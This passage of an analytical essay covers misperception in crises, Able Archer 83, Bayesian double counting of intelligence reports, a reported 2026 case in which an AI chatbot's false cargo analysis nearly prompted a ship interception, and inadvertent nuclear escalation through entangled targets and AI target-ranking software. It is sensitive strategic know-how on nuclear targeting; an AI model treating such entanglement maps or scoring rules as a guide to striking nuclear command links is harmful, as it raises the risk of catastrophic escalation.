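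A visible spiral doesn't show that misperception caused a conflict, either. From the 1930s until Pearl Harbor, the United States and Japan answered each other's moves with growing hostility, and both misread a good deal. But Jervis held that the exchange mostly revealed an existing conflict, because Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China and the United States would rather fight than accept it. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare reserve the term "spiral model" for conflicts fuelled by misperception, and separate these from spirals in which the competition for security is real. Gavin, in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, recalls being astonished to realise that Jervis, late in his career, did not think the security dilemma had caused the Cold War.

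Judging beliefs by how things turned out is also unreliable. A leader who puts the chance of an attack at 90 per cent may have judged the odds correctly even if no attack comes. Jervis points out that only a large number of cases could show that the estimate was wrong, and major crises are rare.

### The dispute over Able Archer 83

In November 1983, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, in which headquarters staff rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. They exchanged messages, and few troops moved. Relations with Moscow were already very poor. In September, Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner, and a Soviet warning system had falsely reported American missile launches. New American missiles were also about to arrive in West Germany. During the exercise, the Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert.

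The meaning of the alert is still in dispute. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews the work of the intelligence agencies, criticised that conclusion. Its review, declassified in 2015, warned that the United States might unintentionally have placed relations "on a hair trigger". In 2020 the historian Simon Miles used records from the Soviet bloc to argue, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, that Moscow had not feared an imminent attack.

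The alert fits either view. Commanders might have ordered it because they believed the exercise could be cover for a first strike, or because prudent commanders take precautions whenever an enemy rehearses nuclear war nearby. Treating a precaution by the air force as the considered belief of the Politburo would overestimate how unified the Soviet side was.

The evidence reaching Moscow was also unreliable. Since 1981 the KGB had required its officers abroad to report signs of preparation for a surprise nuclear attack, under a programme called RYaN. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said that officers sent in alarming reports they did not believe, because headquarters had asked for them. Headquarters could then read these reports as confirmation of the fear that had prompted the request. A language model could plausibly create the same problem by producing weak evidence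 of hostile intent when an analyst asks it to list the signs.

The American response is less disputed. Leonard Perroots, the chief intelligence officer for US air forces in Europe, learned of the unusual Soviet activity and advised against raising the American alert to match it. The 1990 review credited the officers with acting correctly, but on instinct and without informed guidance. Their restraint gave up very little if Soviet leaders were calm, and it may have stopped a spiral at the second step if they were frightened. A planner with a rule to match every rise in enemy readiness would have recommended raising the alert.

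### From a false belief to a first strike

Jervis found it hard to see how a nuclear war could begin while both sides expected it to be ruinous, unless one of them decided that war was coming anyway. That side would then be choosing between striking first and being struck, rather than between peace and war. The likelihood of war at that point depends partly on what each side believes the other believes, so an outside observer cannot determine whether war is coming, however much they observe.

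People also take worse gambles when they face a loss. In an example Jervis takes from research on choice, most people facing a certain loss of $10 prefer a 20 per cent chance of losing $55, although the gamble costs $11 on average. A leader who believes that waiting means certain disaster may similarly seize on a small chance of escaping unharmed. A planner that minimised expected losses would accept the $10 loss, so software could be steadier than a frightened leader in this respect, but it would still need a sound estimate of how likely an enemy attack was.

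### Counting the same report twice

Suppose the enemy is preparing an attack in 2 per cent of crises of a certain kind. A warning system detects 90 per cent of real preparations and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other cases. It has just reported that the enemy is preparing an attack.

In 1,000 such crises there would be only 20 real preparations and 980 chances for a false alarm, so many people's first guess, near 90 per cent, would be too high.

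| | Attack in preparation | No attack in preparation | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 crises | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Crises with one report | 18 | 98 | about 16% |
| Crises with two independent reports | 16.2 | 9.8 | about 62% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which here is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. The old odds are 2 to 98, or about 0.02. One report raises them to about 0.18, a probability of about 16 per cent. A second, independent report multiplies the odds by 9 again, raising them to about 1.65, a probability of about 62 per cent.

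Multiplying a second time is valid only if the two reports are independent. If the second report just rewords the first, it would have appeared whether or not an attack was coming, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 16 per cent. An officer who doesn't know the two share an origin will multiply by 9 anyway, and a commander who would act on anything above an even chance will now act, even though nobody has lied or made an arithmetic error. A third copy would raise the officer's estimate to about 94 per cent.

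Most real pairs of sources fall between full independence and mere copying. Suppose that whatever causes a false alarm in the first source also causes one in the second source half the time, and that the second source still detects 90 per cent of real preparations. The second source's likelihood ratio is then 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, and agreement between the two sources raises the probability only to about 25 per cent.

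The starting probability, or prior, also matters. An analyst who starts at 20 per cent, because they regard the enemy as aggressive, reaches 69 per cent after a single report, while one who starts at 2 per cent reaches 16. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, and their dispute is the one between the deterrence and spiral models. The first analyst's suspicion becomes a bias if it also affects which events they count as reports, because the prior then enters the calculation twice.

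### The Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American military aircraft took off because of a false report that a Chinese vessel in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

An analyst at US Special Operations Command questioned an AI chatbot using intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst did not notice the error and used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.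 The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing to intercept the vessel.

Officials examined the report more closely only shortly before the planned operation. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account, in which they "dug deeper", learned that the analyst had generated the report with the help of AI, and found that the chatbot had misidentified the material on board. They called off the interception, and the ship went on its way.

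This entire account comes from four unnamed sources who spoke to CNN. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and another source said that planes were in the air. A single source said that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war." CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered its questions.

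The articles that followed retell CNN's account, so they don't independently confirm it. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* mistakenly credits a special operations analyst with discovering the fault, but according to CNN, the analyst wrote the report and other officials found the fault in it.

Multiple sources make the core of the story fairly credible. The claim about a war is weaker, because it predicts how China would have responded to a boarding that never happened. The boarding would have been a deliberate American act based on a false belief, and China could have responded with anything from a protest to force.

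How much AI is to blame is also debatable. American intelligence made a similar mistake without chatbots in 1993, when it insisted that the Chinese freighter *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. An inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. In 2026 the chatbot supplied the false conclusion, but the second use of AI may have mattered just as much, because a finished report in the usual format doesn't invite questions the way one analyst's rough note does. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the error happened under direct human supervision. People were involved at every stage, but until the final check they seem to have seen the conclusion without the evidence for it.

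CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before, and that the military had no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in identifying and selecting targets. Officials also told CNN that different parts of the government used different tools under different safety standards.

### Guessing and missed signals

When a chatbot guesses wrong instead of declining to answer, an analyst is left with a false fact rather than a gap. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models do this on questions they don't answer correctly. Its tests in autumn 2026 found wide differences between leading models.

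A guessing rate is the share of the questions a model can't answer on which it guesses instead of declining, so it differs from the overall error rate. Suppose that a model can answer 60 of 100 questions. If it guesses on half of the rest, it gives 20 wrong answers and declines 20 times. If it guesses on only 5 per cent of the rest, it gives two wrong answers. The results show that a buyer who cares about guessing can choose a model that does less of it. They don't show how often an intelligence tool would invent a cargo, because the test covers factual questions, and reading a manifest alongside intercepted messages is a different task.

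Facts about cargo are also easier to check than beliefs about intentions. In the strategist Kenneth Payne's simulated crises, language models often misforecast what their opponents would do. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes an earlier wargame in which human players commanded forces with advanced AI and autonomous systems in a future crisis in East Asia. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed their forces' level of autonomy to signal resolve.

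That kind of signal is easy to misread, since giving machines more freedom to fire may be a threat, a precaution or a way to cope with a shortage of operators. Wong and colleagues concluded that machines might be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly those of de-escalation. A ship that slows down and turns away may be offering a way out, but software that tracks only positions and weapon ranges might classify it as a better target. One game with imagined technology can suggest such a problem but can't measure it. Today's language models read diplomatic messages far better than the systems of 2020 did, but that doesn't show they would give the right weight to an offer of restraint in the middle of a fight.

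### Tracing and confirming a report

The interception stopped after officials made an ordinary check of the intelligence behind the report. A rule could require that check before any operation begins, and software could make it faster by attaching the original source to each claim and separating what the source contains from what a model inferred. The software would then show "the manifest lists these items" as source content and "the items are nuclear components" as an inference, with a name attached to the inference.

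Tracing also exposes double counting. If three reports all lead back to one intercepted message, a commander can treat them as one. But the label has to stay attached through every summary and reformatting, and the analyst's second use of AI in the ship case shows how easily it could be lost.

Confirmation should come from a source that would fail in a different way. Asking a second language model to read the same manifest gives little protection if both models learned to make similar errors from similar text. A photograph of the cargo or a port official's record would be stronger confirmation. In the numerical example, if an independent source of the same quality looked for preparations and found none, the probability would fall from 16 back to 2 per cent. Staff therefore need to report searches that find nothing, which a tool that displays only alarms would leave out.

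### Time to decide

Waiting is valuable when new evidence may arrive and delay does little harm. Jervis argued in 1978 that states that can survive a surprise attack have a margin of time and error, so they need not act at the first ambiguous sign of danger. He preferred, where possible, to break one large transaction into a series of small ones, so that each side can see how the other behaves before risking more. A navy can do the same by shadowing a ship and questioning its owner before sending an armed party.

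Planning software will tend to use up this margin if its users value it mainly for speed. A fixed pause before acts that could cross a threshold would protect some of the margin, but only if somebody uses the time to look for contrary evidence. There may be no time to pause once missiles are in flight, so most of the benefit would come from pausing before earlier decisions about alerts and deployments.

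### Hotlines and agreed notifications

A government can also ask the other side directly. Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled between them. The content of a message can matter as much as its speed. When Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles, he also told Kennedy that the Soviet Union understood perfectly well it could not successfully attack the United States. Jervis reads this as reassurance that Washington had no reason to strike first.

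A hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even if the other side answers, they will interpret what they hear in the light of what they already believe, as Spanish leaders did with McKinley's speech.

Agreed notifications tell the other side what to expect. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European and North American states agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. A threshold based on troop numbers would have missed the most alarming part of Able Archer, which was the messages. It would also miss changes in an AI planner's software or delegated authority, which may alter how a force behaves without any troops moving. States could agree to announce large tests of automated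 command systems, or to say when a drone has strayed because of a fault, though the other side would have to decide whether to believe them.

### Openness can help an aggressor

Measures that calm a frightened state can also help a predatory one. Jervis warned that leaders who are very alert to the security dilemma may mistake an aggressor for an insecure defender of the status quo. The First World War had taught British leaders to be alert to it, which predisposed them to think that Hitler only wanted to redress limited grievances. A properly announced exercise can hide the assembly of an invasion force. A government that explains exactly when its AI planner will recommend a strike also tells its enemy how far it can safely go.

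Access to the other side's private messages wouldn't remove the difficulty of judging its intentions. The historian Robert Seton-Watson argued that even the most anti-Russian members of Disraeli's cabinet would have felt reassured if they could have read the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. Jervis replies that if the cabinet could have read them, the tsar could have used them to deceive it, so the telegrams would have lost their value as evidence.

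In the earlier case, one warning report raised the probability of an attack to 16 per cent. If peaceful states announce 90 per cent of their exercises and attackers announce half of theirs as cover, an announcement lowers that probability only to about 9 per cent, while the absence of one raises it to about 48 per cent. Under these assumptions, a notification agreement provides modest reassurance and a much stronger warning, so a state that suspects its rival has its own reason to want one.

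Jervis's general advice was to choose policies that won't fail disastrously if the assumption behind them is wrong, combining a visible willingness to fight with a credible willingness to consider the other side's interests. He admitted that neither governments nor scholars had worked out how to do this well. A telephone line, a traced report or advance word of an exercise is relatively safe, because it gives an aggressor very little to exploit. Publishing the limits at which a planner will act, or standing down forces on the strength of a promise, could do great harm if the other side turns out to belong in the bottom row of the table.

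## How conventional operations put nuclear forces at risk

In a large conventional war, a government may lose missile submarines and warning radars even though nobody on the other side has decided to attack its nuclear deterrent. It can be right about these losses and still misread the enemy's intent. Barry Posen explained how this could lead to nuclear war, first in an article on NATO's northern flank, *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (Posen, 1982), and then in a book, *Inadvertent Escalation* (Posen, 1992).

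Posen uses "inadvertent escalation" more narrowly than RAND does. He was concerned with large conventional operations that produce "patterns of damage or threat" to the main elements of a state's nuclear forces, as quoted in a Stanton Foundation memo. NATO's Tomahawks, which alarmed the Bosnian Serbs but put no nuclear weapons at risk, would not fit his definition. The escalation he describes grows out of ordinary fighting on land, at sea and in the air, rather than from a mindless accident or a preference for nuclear war.

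### From a radar to a nuclear decision

Suppose a state keeps losing aircraft to an enemy's air defences. Its planners move the enemy's long-range radars to the top of the target list, because the defending missiles are nearly useless without them. That reason is sensible and purely conventional, but the radars also cover the area where the enemy hides its mobile nuclear missiles. Once the radars are gone, bombers could reach those missiles with much less warning.

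When conventional strikes destroy a country's radars, its leaders cannot easily tell whether the attacker also plans to destroy their nuclear missiles, because an attacker with that aim would have started with the same radars. A public assurance that the missiles are not a target does little to settle the question, since the attacker would give one whatever it intended.

The result is use-or-lose pressure, the incentive to fire weapons, or to spread the authority to fire them, before the enemy destroys them or cuts them off. In *Technology, Doctrine, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, James Acton, a physicist by training who works on nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, writes that a state in this position might threaten nuclear use to make the attacks stop, or give field commanders advance authority to launch. In the extreme, it might use nuclear weapons first, most likely in a limited way.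 Acton adds that governments tend to be pessimistic about whether their arsenals would survive an attack, and that war could make this pessimism intense.

The attacker escalated inadvertently when it bombed the radars, but if the victim responds with a nuclear weapon, it escalates deliberately, because it knows what using one means. The best time to interrupt this sequence is before the first conventional strike, when the attacker may not realise that its decision carries a nuclear risk.

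### Offensive plans, fog and weak political control

Posen used organisation theory, the study of how large institutions behave, as part of his explanation for why planners overlook these links, which he did not attribute to carelessness. Armed forces tend to prefer offensive plans because the attacker picks the time and place and can fight the way it prepared to. Offensives also reach deep into enemy territory, where states keep many of their nuclear bases and command posts. Even an attack that its planners regard as protective can therefore make the other side less secure, which is another instance of the security dilemma.

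Once the fighting starts, information arrives late or wrong. A crew may not know exactly what it has hit. The victim may not know whether a submarine that has stopped reporting has sunk or is hiding, or whether a radio link failed because a bunker was bombed or because a cable broke. This fog of war makes it hard for the attacker to notice that it is damaging nuclear forces, and hard for the victim to judge how much of its force remains.

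Political leaders could correct for both problems, but only if they know what their forces are about to do. They usually set the aims of a war and some broad limits, and leave the operations to commanders. Posen argued in a 1982 article that the leaders of both superpowers had to recognise the escalatory pressures of conventional war and guard against them, or those pressures might drive them to decisions they did not intend or want. Like Bethmann-Hollweg in 1914, a leader may learn only later what a plan involved. One who approved "air superiority" may find that the plan began with attacks on the enemy's early-warning network.

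### The hunt for Soviet missile submarines

The northern flank was Posen's clearest case. The Soviet Northern Fleet operated from the Kola Peninsula, next to Norway. In a European war, NATO would have depended on ships carrying troops and supplies across the Atlantic, and Soviet attack submarines from Kola could have sunk them. NATO therefore had a strong conventional reason to fight submarines in the north.

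The Soviet Union also kept submarines there whose nuclear missiles were meant to survive an American first strike, and Moscow planned to protect them by turning the Barents Sea into a defended bastion. The US Navy's Maritime Strategy of the 1980s called for sending American submarines into those waters and aircraft carriers north to strike the Kola Peninsula. In Dmitry Filipoff's interview *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*, Posen recalled that the carrier plan had seemed absurdly risky for the ships, given how little the airstrikes would gain.

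The submarine plan worried Posen for a different reason. NATO's doctrine of Flexible Response was supposed to prolong the conventional phase of a war and so postpone any decision about nuclear weapons. Sinking Soviet missile submarines would have made the conventional phase "the first phase of a counterforce nuclear attack", meaning an attack on the enemy's nuclear weapons. Posen feared Moscow might see it that way and use nuclear weapons to warn the United States off.

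An example with invented numbers shows how Moscow's position would have worsened. Suppose Soviet leaders had ten missile submarines at sea and lost three in the first six days. Before the war, they thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the United States would try to disarm them. Losing three would be 60 per cent likely in a disarming campaign and 40 per cent likely in a hunt for attack submarines that also caught missile submarines. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5, so the probability of a disarming campaign rises to about 14 per cent.

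Soviet leaders have therefore learned very little about American intentions from the losses, but they have seven submarines left instead of ten. If they believe they need at least four to retaliate, and they keep losing one every two days, they'll reach that minimum in another six days, whatever Washington intends. A message that convinces them the hunt is purely conventional would lower the 14 per cent but wouldn't slow the sinkings.

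Supporters of the forward campaign argued that a threat to the Soviet missile submarines would force Soviet attack submarines to stay home and guard them. Posen thought the mere existence of American attack submarines already had this effect, because Moscow couldn't rule out a raid on the bastion and so would not risk its best submarines in the Atlantic. He would have relied on NATO's barriers off Norway's North Cape and in the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and held the offensive in reserve.

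Posen doubted that the Navy would wait for fighting to start. Missile submarines are much easier to find if a hunter can follow them as they leave port, so commanders have reason to send their own submarines into the Barents Sea during a crisis. He feared that such a surge would speed up the crisis and might produce "an entirely unnecessary war." A tactical preference for tracking submarines from port could thus have left political leaders less time to negotiate.

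Nobody knows how Moscow would have reacted. Posen thinks the Soviet Union knew exactly what the US Navy intended, probably with help from the Walker spy ring, but he knows of no thorough search of the Soviet archives that would show whether the threat deterred Moscow. Advance knowledge could have made the losses less shocking, because Moscow had planned for them, but it could equally have persuaded Soviet leaders to act early.

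### Shared systems and missiles that look alike

The missile submarines Posen wrote about had mainly a nuclear role, while much of the equipment that worries Acton also has a conventional one. Specialists call this overlap entanglement. It gives an enemy a direct conventional reason to attack equipment that a nuclear force depends on.

| System | Conventional job | Nuclear job | Why an enemy might attack it in a conventional war |
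|---|---|---|---|
| US early-warning satellites | Guide regional missile defences | Detect a nuclear attack | China wants its conventional missiles to get through |
| Russian space-tracking radars | Follow satellites | Warn of attacks on nuclear forces | The United States wants to protect its satellites |
| Chinese missile command centres | Direct conventional missiles | May also direct nuclear missiles | The United States wants to stop the missile fire |
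| China's DF-26 missile | Carries a conventional warhead | The same missile body can carry a nuclear one | The United States wants to destroy missiles before launch |

The Russian example comes from Ankit Panda and Acton, in *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*. They also note that in its 2019 annual report on Chinese military power, the Pentagon acknowledged for the first time that attacks on the command centres of China's conventional missile forces could inadvertently weaken the country's nuclear command and create use-or-lose pressure.

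*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) describes two ways such an attack could lead to escalation besides fear of losing weapons. In "misinterpreted warning", a state loses a dual-use sensor and concludes that the enemy is preparing to use nuclear weapons. The United States could read an attack on its early-warning satellites this way, although its arsenal would be in no danger. In the "damage-limitation window", a state plans to blunt a nuclear attack by destroying or intercepting enemy missiles. As it loses the sensors it needs for that, it may feel it has to act while it still can. Both mechanisms can affect a country whose weapons are very hard to destroy, so a survivable arsenal doesn't fully remove the risk.

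China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, which creates risks even before launch. If American analysts mistake conventional missiles for nuclear ones, Washington may think that China is considering nuclear use and respond with threats. The opposite mistake may be worse, because American forces could destroy nuclear missiles they believe are conventional. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton calls this "extremely escalatory" from China's perspective.

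Even if each missile labelled conventional has only a 5 per cent chance of carrying a nuclear warhead, destroying 20 of them carries a 64 per cent chance of hitting at least one nuclear weapon, assuming the errors are independent. Acton also reports that some Chinese strategists expect the United States to destroy their nuclear forces one at a time and dismiss each strike as an accident. Those strategists might therefore take a sincere apology as a sign of a deliberate disarming attack.

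He is less worried about a DF-26 already in flight. The United States could wait for it to land and learn whether its warhead was nuclear or conventional, because the US arsenal would survive either way. A country with a small arsenal and poor early warning might not feel able to wait.

### A war over Taiwan

*Would China Go Nuclear?* (Caitlin Talmadge, 2017) applies Posen's framework to an American conventional campaign against China. *Article Review 85* (Nicola Leveringhaus, 2017) lists the four categories of nuclear-relevant target in that analysis: the weapons themselves, their delivery platforms, the conventional forces that support them, and the networks that carry information and orders. A campaign over Taiwan could affect several of these at once. Strikes on coastal ports and communications could leave China's missile submarines cut off and unprotected, and attacks on conventional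 missiles could hit nuclear ones kept nearby.

Talmadge found that even the campaign's heaviest American attacks were unlikely to directly threaten the land-based intercontinental missiles on which China mainly depended for retaliation. The missiles' launch brigades were mostly far from the fighting, and Chinese command arrangements had backups. The danger lay in how leaders might interpret the attacks. The outcome would depend on whether China believed that the United States believed that China could hide a couple of dozen mobile missiles. If Chinese leaders lost that confidence, limited nuclear use might seem to be their "least-bad response", as Talmadge puts it.

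Talmadge's historical evidence is the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969, when China put nuclear weapons on alert, apparently because its leaders feared an imminent Soviet attack. Leveringhaus considers this weak support for Talmadge's argument because China was emerging from the fiercest phase of the Cultural Revolution, its arsenal was only five years old, and researchers have not fully explored either side's archives. Leveringhaus also objects that Talmadge says the outcome depends on perceptions but bases her account of Chinese views on strategists and former officers rather than on the leaders who would make the decisions.

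Both criticisms have merit. Talmadge's account of the targets is much better supported than any prediction about what Xi Jinping would conclude from seeing them hit. The targets have also changed. Talmadge (2021) told a US congressional commission that important changes were under way in a Chinese arsenal that had once been small, vulnerable and at low readiness. With more missiles, China can lose a few without fearing for its deterrent, but a larger force still needs working command links.

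### How likely is a nuclear response?

Several specialists think the danger is small. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar of nuclear strategy, examined three ways a major conventional war between China and the United States could lead to nuclear use: use-or-lose pressure, unauthorised or accidental launch, and attempts to limit damage. *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation* concludes that the overall risk is "extremely low". In 2015 Dennis Blair, a former commander of US forces in the Pacific, put the odds of a nuclear exchange "somewhere between nil and zero". In a letter that Arcanum published as *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), he complained that Talmadge assumed an immediate, full-scale American assault on Chinese military targets.

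The disagreement about probability is narrower than it sounds. *Beijing's Nuclear Option*, a later article by Talmadge in Al Majalla, says that the risk is "not high in absolute terms" but that the consequences would be devastating. The forecasting exercise in *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2026) put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the two countries by 2030 at 1.3 per cent. The estimate was 3.4 per cent if the United States deployed nuclear weapons in the region and 1.1 per cent if it did not. These figures cover every route to an exchange and include the chance that a war starts at all, so they don't measure how dangerous conventional strikes would be once a war was under way.

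Leaders may also tolerate the losses, as Russia has had to. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia, and in June 2025 they damaged or destroyed nuclear-capable bombers that Russia had used to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which is evidence against the claim that damage to nuclear forces automatically leads to nuclear use. But Ukraine had no nuclear weapons with which to exploit the damage, and Russia still had its submarines, silos and mobile missiles. Russia might have interpreted the same losses differently if the United States had inflicted them.

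*Pathways to Disaster* (2023), published by the Dutch research institute Clingendael, judged the risk of inadvertent escalation between NATO and Russia serious and underrated. It argued that Russia's weakening conventional forces made it harder for Moscow to tell offensive from defensive moves, and that Russian command and intelligence systems were deteriorating while under attack. The Stockholm institute SIPRI also considers inadvertent escalation a neglected danger in northern Europe, where NATO and Russian forces have had several close encounters in the Baltic.

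A different objection is that a leader might care more about losing the war than losing the deterrent. *Preventing Escalation During Conventional Wars* (Lieber and Press, 2015) argues that a weak state fighting the United States has a rational incentive to use nuclear weapons to force a stalemate. Its leaders have watched American forces defeat Panama, Serbia and Iraq, and know that defeated leaders often lose their freedom or their lives. NATO had a similar plan when it expected to lose a conventional war to the Warsaw Pact. The Carnegie volume *Entanglement* finds a similar idea in Russian strategy, that limited nuclear use might compel NATO to end a long air campaign.

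On this account, a successful campaign would be dangerous even if it spared every nuclear-relevant target. Choosing targets better would therefore do little good, and the main remedy would be to offer the enemy an outcome it could survive, which is a large practical difference from Posen's argument. The two accounts can also combine, since Lieber and Press regard attacks on command systems as inherently escalatory, and attacks on nuclear weapons as more so.

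Some threats to nuclear forces that look like side effects of conventional operations are also deliberate policy. Advocates of the Maritime Strategy wanted to threaten Soviet missile submarines, both to tie down their escorts and to deter an invasion by raising its risks. To that extent, Posen's best-known case was partly deliberate. In *A North Korean SSBN is an Advertent Escalation Risk*, Robert Kelly (2026) argues that a North Korean missile submarine could be the most likely trigger for a deliberate allied attack, because it would make the North's weapons harder to destroy in a crisis. In that case, the allies would attack to keep the North's nuclear force vulnerable, and telling them about the nuclear consequences would not restrain them.

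### What a target list leaves out

An AI planner that ranks targets needs a score for each. In a conventional campaign, the score would normally reflect conventional effect, such as how many enemy aircraft a strike would keep on the ground. If a command centre also passes orders to nuclear missiles, the score would not reflect that unless somebody supplied the fact and gave it a weight.

Human planners leave such facts out as well. The Pentagon's 2013 document on Air-Sea Battle, its concept for fighting through defences like China's, made disrupting the enemy's command systems one of three goals. The Stanton Foundation memo points out that the document never mentioned nuclear considerations. A system that learned planning from such documents would learn to leave them out too. Acton notes that in the American military, regional commands plan conventional wars and Strategic Command plans nuclear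 ones. The facts that a conventional planning system lacks may therefore be held at another headquarters, in files its users cannot open.

Automated ranking could plausibly favour the targets that are most dangerous to strike. If the score rewards effect per missile, it will favour hubs on which many units depend, and hubs are a natural place for nuclear and conventional forces to share equipment. A campaign against a nuclear power at the pace of the first day of the 2026 war with Iran could also disable much of a warning network before the enemy's leaders had made sense of the first reports. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war did not show what would follow such an attack on a nuclear power.

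The table below shows how supplying the missing fact changes a ranking, assuming a nuclear response counts as a loss of 10,000 on the planner's scale.

| Target | Conventional score | Added risk of nuclear response | Expected cost | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command centre shared with nuclear missiles | 80 | 0.5% | 50 | 30 |
| Air base | 60 | 0.05% | 5 | 55 |
| Fuel depot | 40 | 0% | 0 | 40 |

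The correction moves the command centre from first place to last among the three targets. If the planner has missiles for only two targets, it won't strike the command centre, but it still will if it has missiles for all three and strikes every target with a score above zero.

In that second case the strike follows the logic of instrumental escalation, because the planner forecast the nuclear risk and accepted it. If the system shows a commander the 0.5 per cent and the commander approves, the escalation is deliberate in the ordinary sense. If it shows only the 30, the commander may approve without learning that the target has a nuclear role. The leaders would then be escalating inadvertently, even though the plan's calculations included the nuclear risk.

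A planner might even count the nuclear damage as a benefit. If its objective includes limiting the harm an enemy could do to its own country, sinking a missile submarine raises its score by removing warheads that might otherwise hit that country. The side effect that worried Posen would then count in favor of the attack. Such a planner would be more dangerous if it knew more about how conventional operations affect nuclear forces.

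### Lists of targets to withhold

Banning the planner from using nuclear weapons would not prevent the sequence Posen describes, because the planner's side carries out only conventional strikes and the other side is the first to use a nuclear weapon. The safeguard has to apply to conventional targeting.

The most direct safeguard is a list of targets that no plan may include without special permission, such as early-warning radars, nuclear command posts and waters where missile submarines patrol. Software can enforce such a list well because it can instantly check every proposed strike against it. The list works best for large, fixed objects with a known function, and badly for the DF-26 missile, whose conventional warhead can be swapped for a nuclear one without changing the missile's appearance. A list that nobody updates can also fail in the same way as the database entry for the Minab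 school.

A list can also help the enemy militarily. If it learns that American forces will not bomb a certain kind of bunker, it can run its conventional war from there. Planners may therefore prefer to withhold a target at the start of a war and let a senior official allow strikes on it later. That official would need to know what has already been destroyed, because destroying one radar may be tolerable, but destroying a fourth leaves the enemy blind.

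### Reviewing the whole plan

Posen concluded in the 1980s that civilian policymakers should examine operational plans themselves. Acton proposes a permanent arrangement in which civilian specialists inside defence departments review war plans and new weapons for escalation risks. They would report to the senior officials who approve those plans and could advise leaders in a crisis. Lieber and Press would require each war plan to contain an explicit "escalation avoidance strategy" and a range of possible end states short of total victory.

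A review of this kind could have caught the problem in the Barents, because the danger came from carrying out a reasonable naval mission where the Soviet Union kept its deterrent. It can also look for substitutes, such as barriers farther south, which may be enough if the aim is to protect shipping. One volume of RAND's *Denial Without Disaster* (2024) does this sort of analysis, tracing possible routes from American long-range strikes to Chinese nuclear first use.

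Governments have been slow to adopt the idea. Congress asked the Pentagon to report on how it made sure its decisions took inadvertent nuclear escalation into account. Panda and Acton observe that the Pentagon left "inadvertent" out of the report's title and dealt mainly with the danger that enemies might underestimate American resolve, without seriously considering that they might overestimate American aims.

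AI planning leaves less time for review. A team can study a plan that takes months to write, but not one that a system rewrites every hour. The team could instead review the objective, the scoring rule and the list of withheld targets in advance, and set conditions that send a revised plan back to people, for example when cumulative damage to an enemy's warning network passes a set level.

### Separating the forces

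States can also separate their nuclear and conventional forces by giving nuclear forces their own command networks, using visibly different missiles for nuclear and conventional warheads, and keeping nuclear units away from likely conventional targets. A state can do this without a treaty. Separation helps only if the enemy knows about it and can tell the two systems apart, and Acton warns that even if China's command systems are separate, American forces could attack the nuclear one by mistake.

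Russia and China may not want to separate their nuclear and conventional forces, because entanglement makes the United States more hesitant to attack the conventional ones, but that does not show that they mixed the forces for this purpose. Peczeli and Bahney (2021) point out that states also put nuclear and conventional systems in the same places during the Cold War, for various reasons. Sharing a base or a network can be cheaper than maintaining separate ones.

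It is often easier to persuade states to make their own nuclear forces harder to destroy, since they already want that. Panda and Acton argue that the risk of unintended nuclear escalation is lowest when both sides are convinced that their own forces would survive. Some methods can add risk, however. Mobile missiles, for example, are safest once they have left their bases, but sending them out in a crisis can look like preparation for an attack. Keeping some of them dispersed at all times, as several countries do with missile submarines, avoids giving that impression.

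### A map that can serve either purpose

An AI planner can account for these links only if someone gives it a record of which radar warns which missile base, which cable carries nuclear orders, and which submarines guard which others. Many entries will be uncertain, and whoever compiles the record has to mark them as unknown. If the software treats missing information as evidence that a target has no nuclear link, it will prefer the targets its own side knows least about.

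The finished map would also be close to a plan for disarming the enemy. A planner told to avoid nuclear command links would use the same data as one told to cut them, and changing the sign of one term in the score could turn the first into the second. A thief who copied the map, or a government that decided during a war to attack those links, would already have much of the information needed for an attack.

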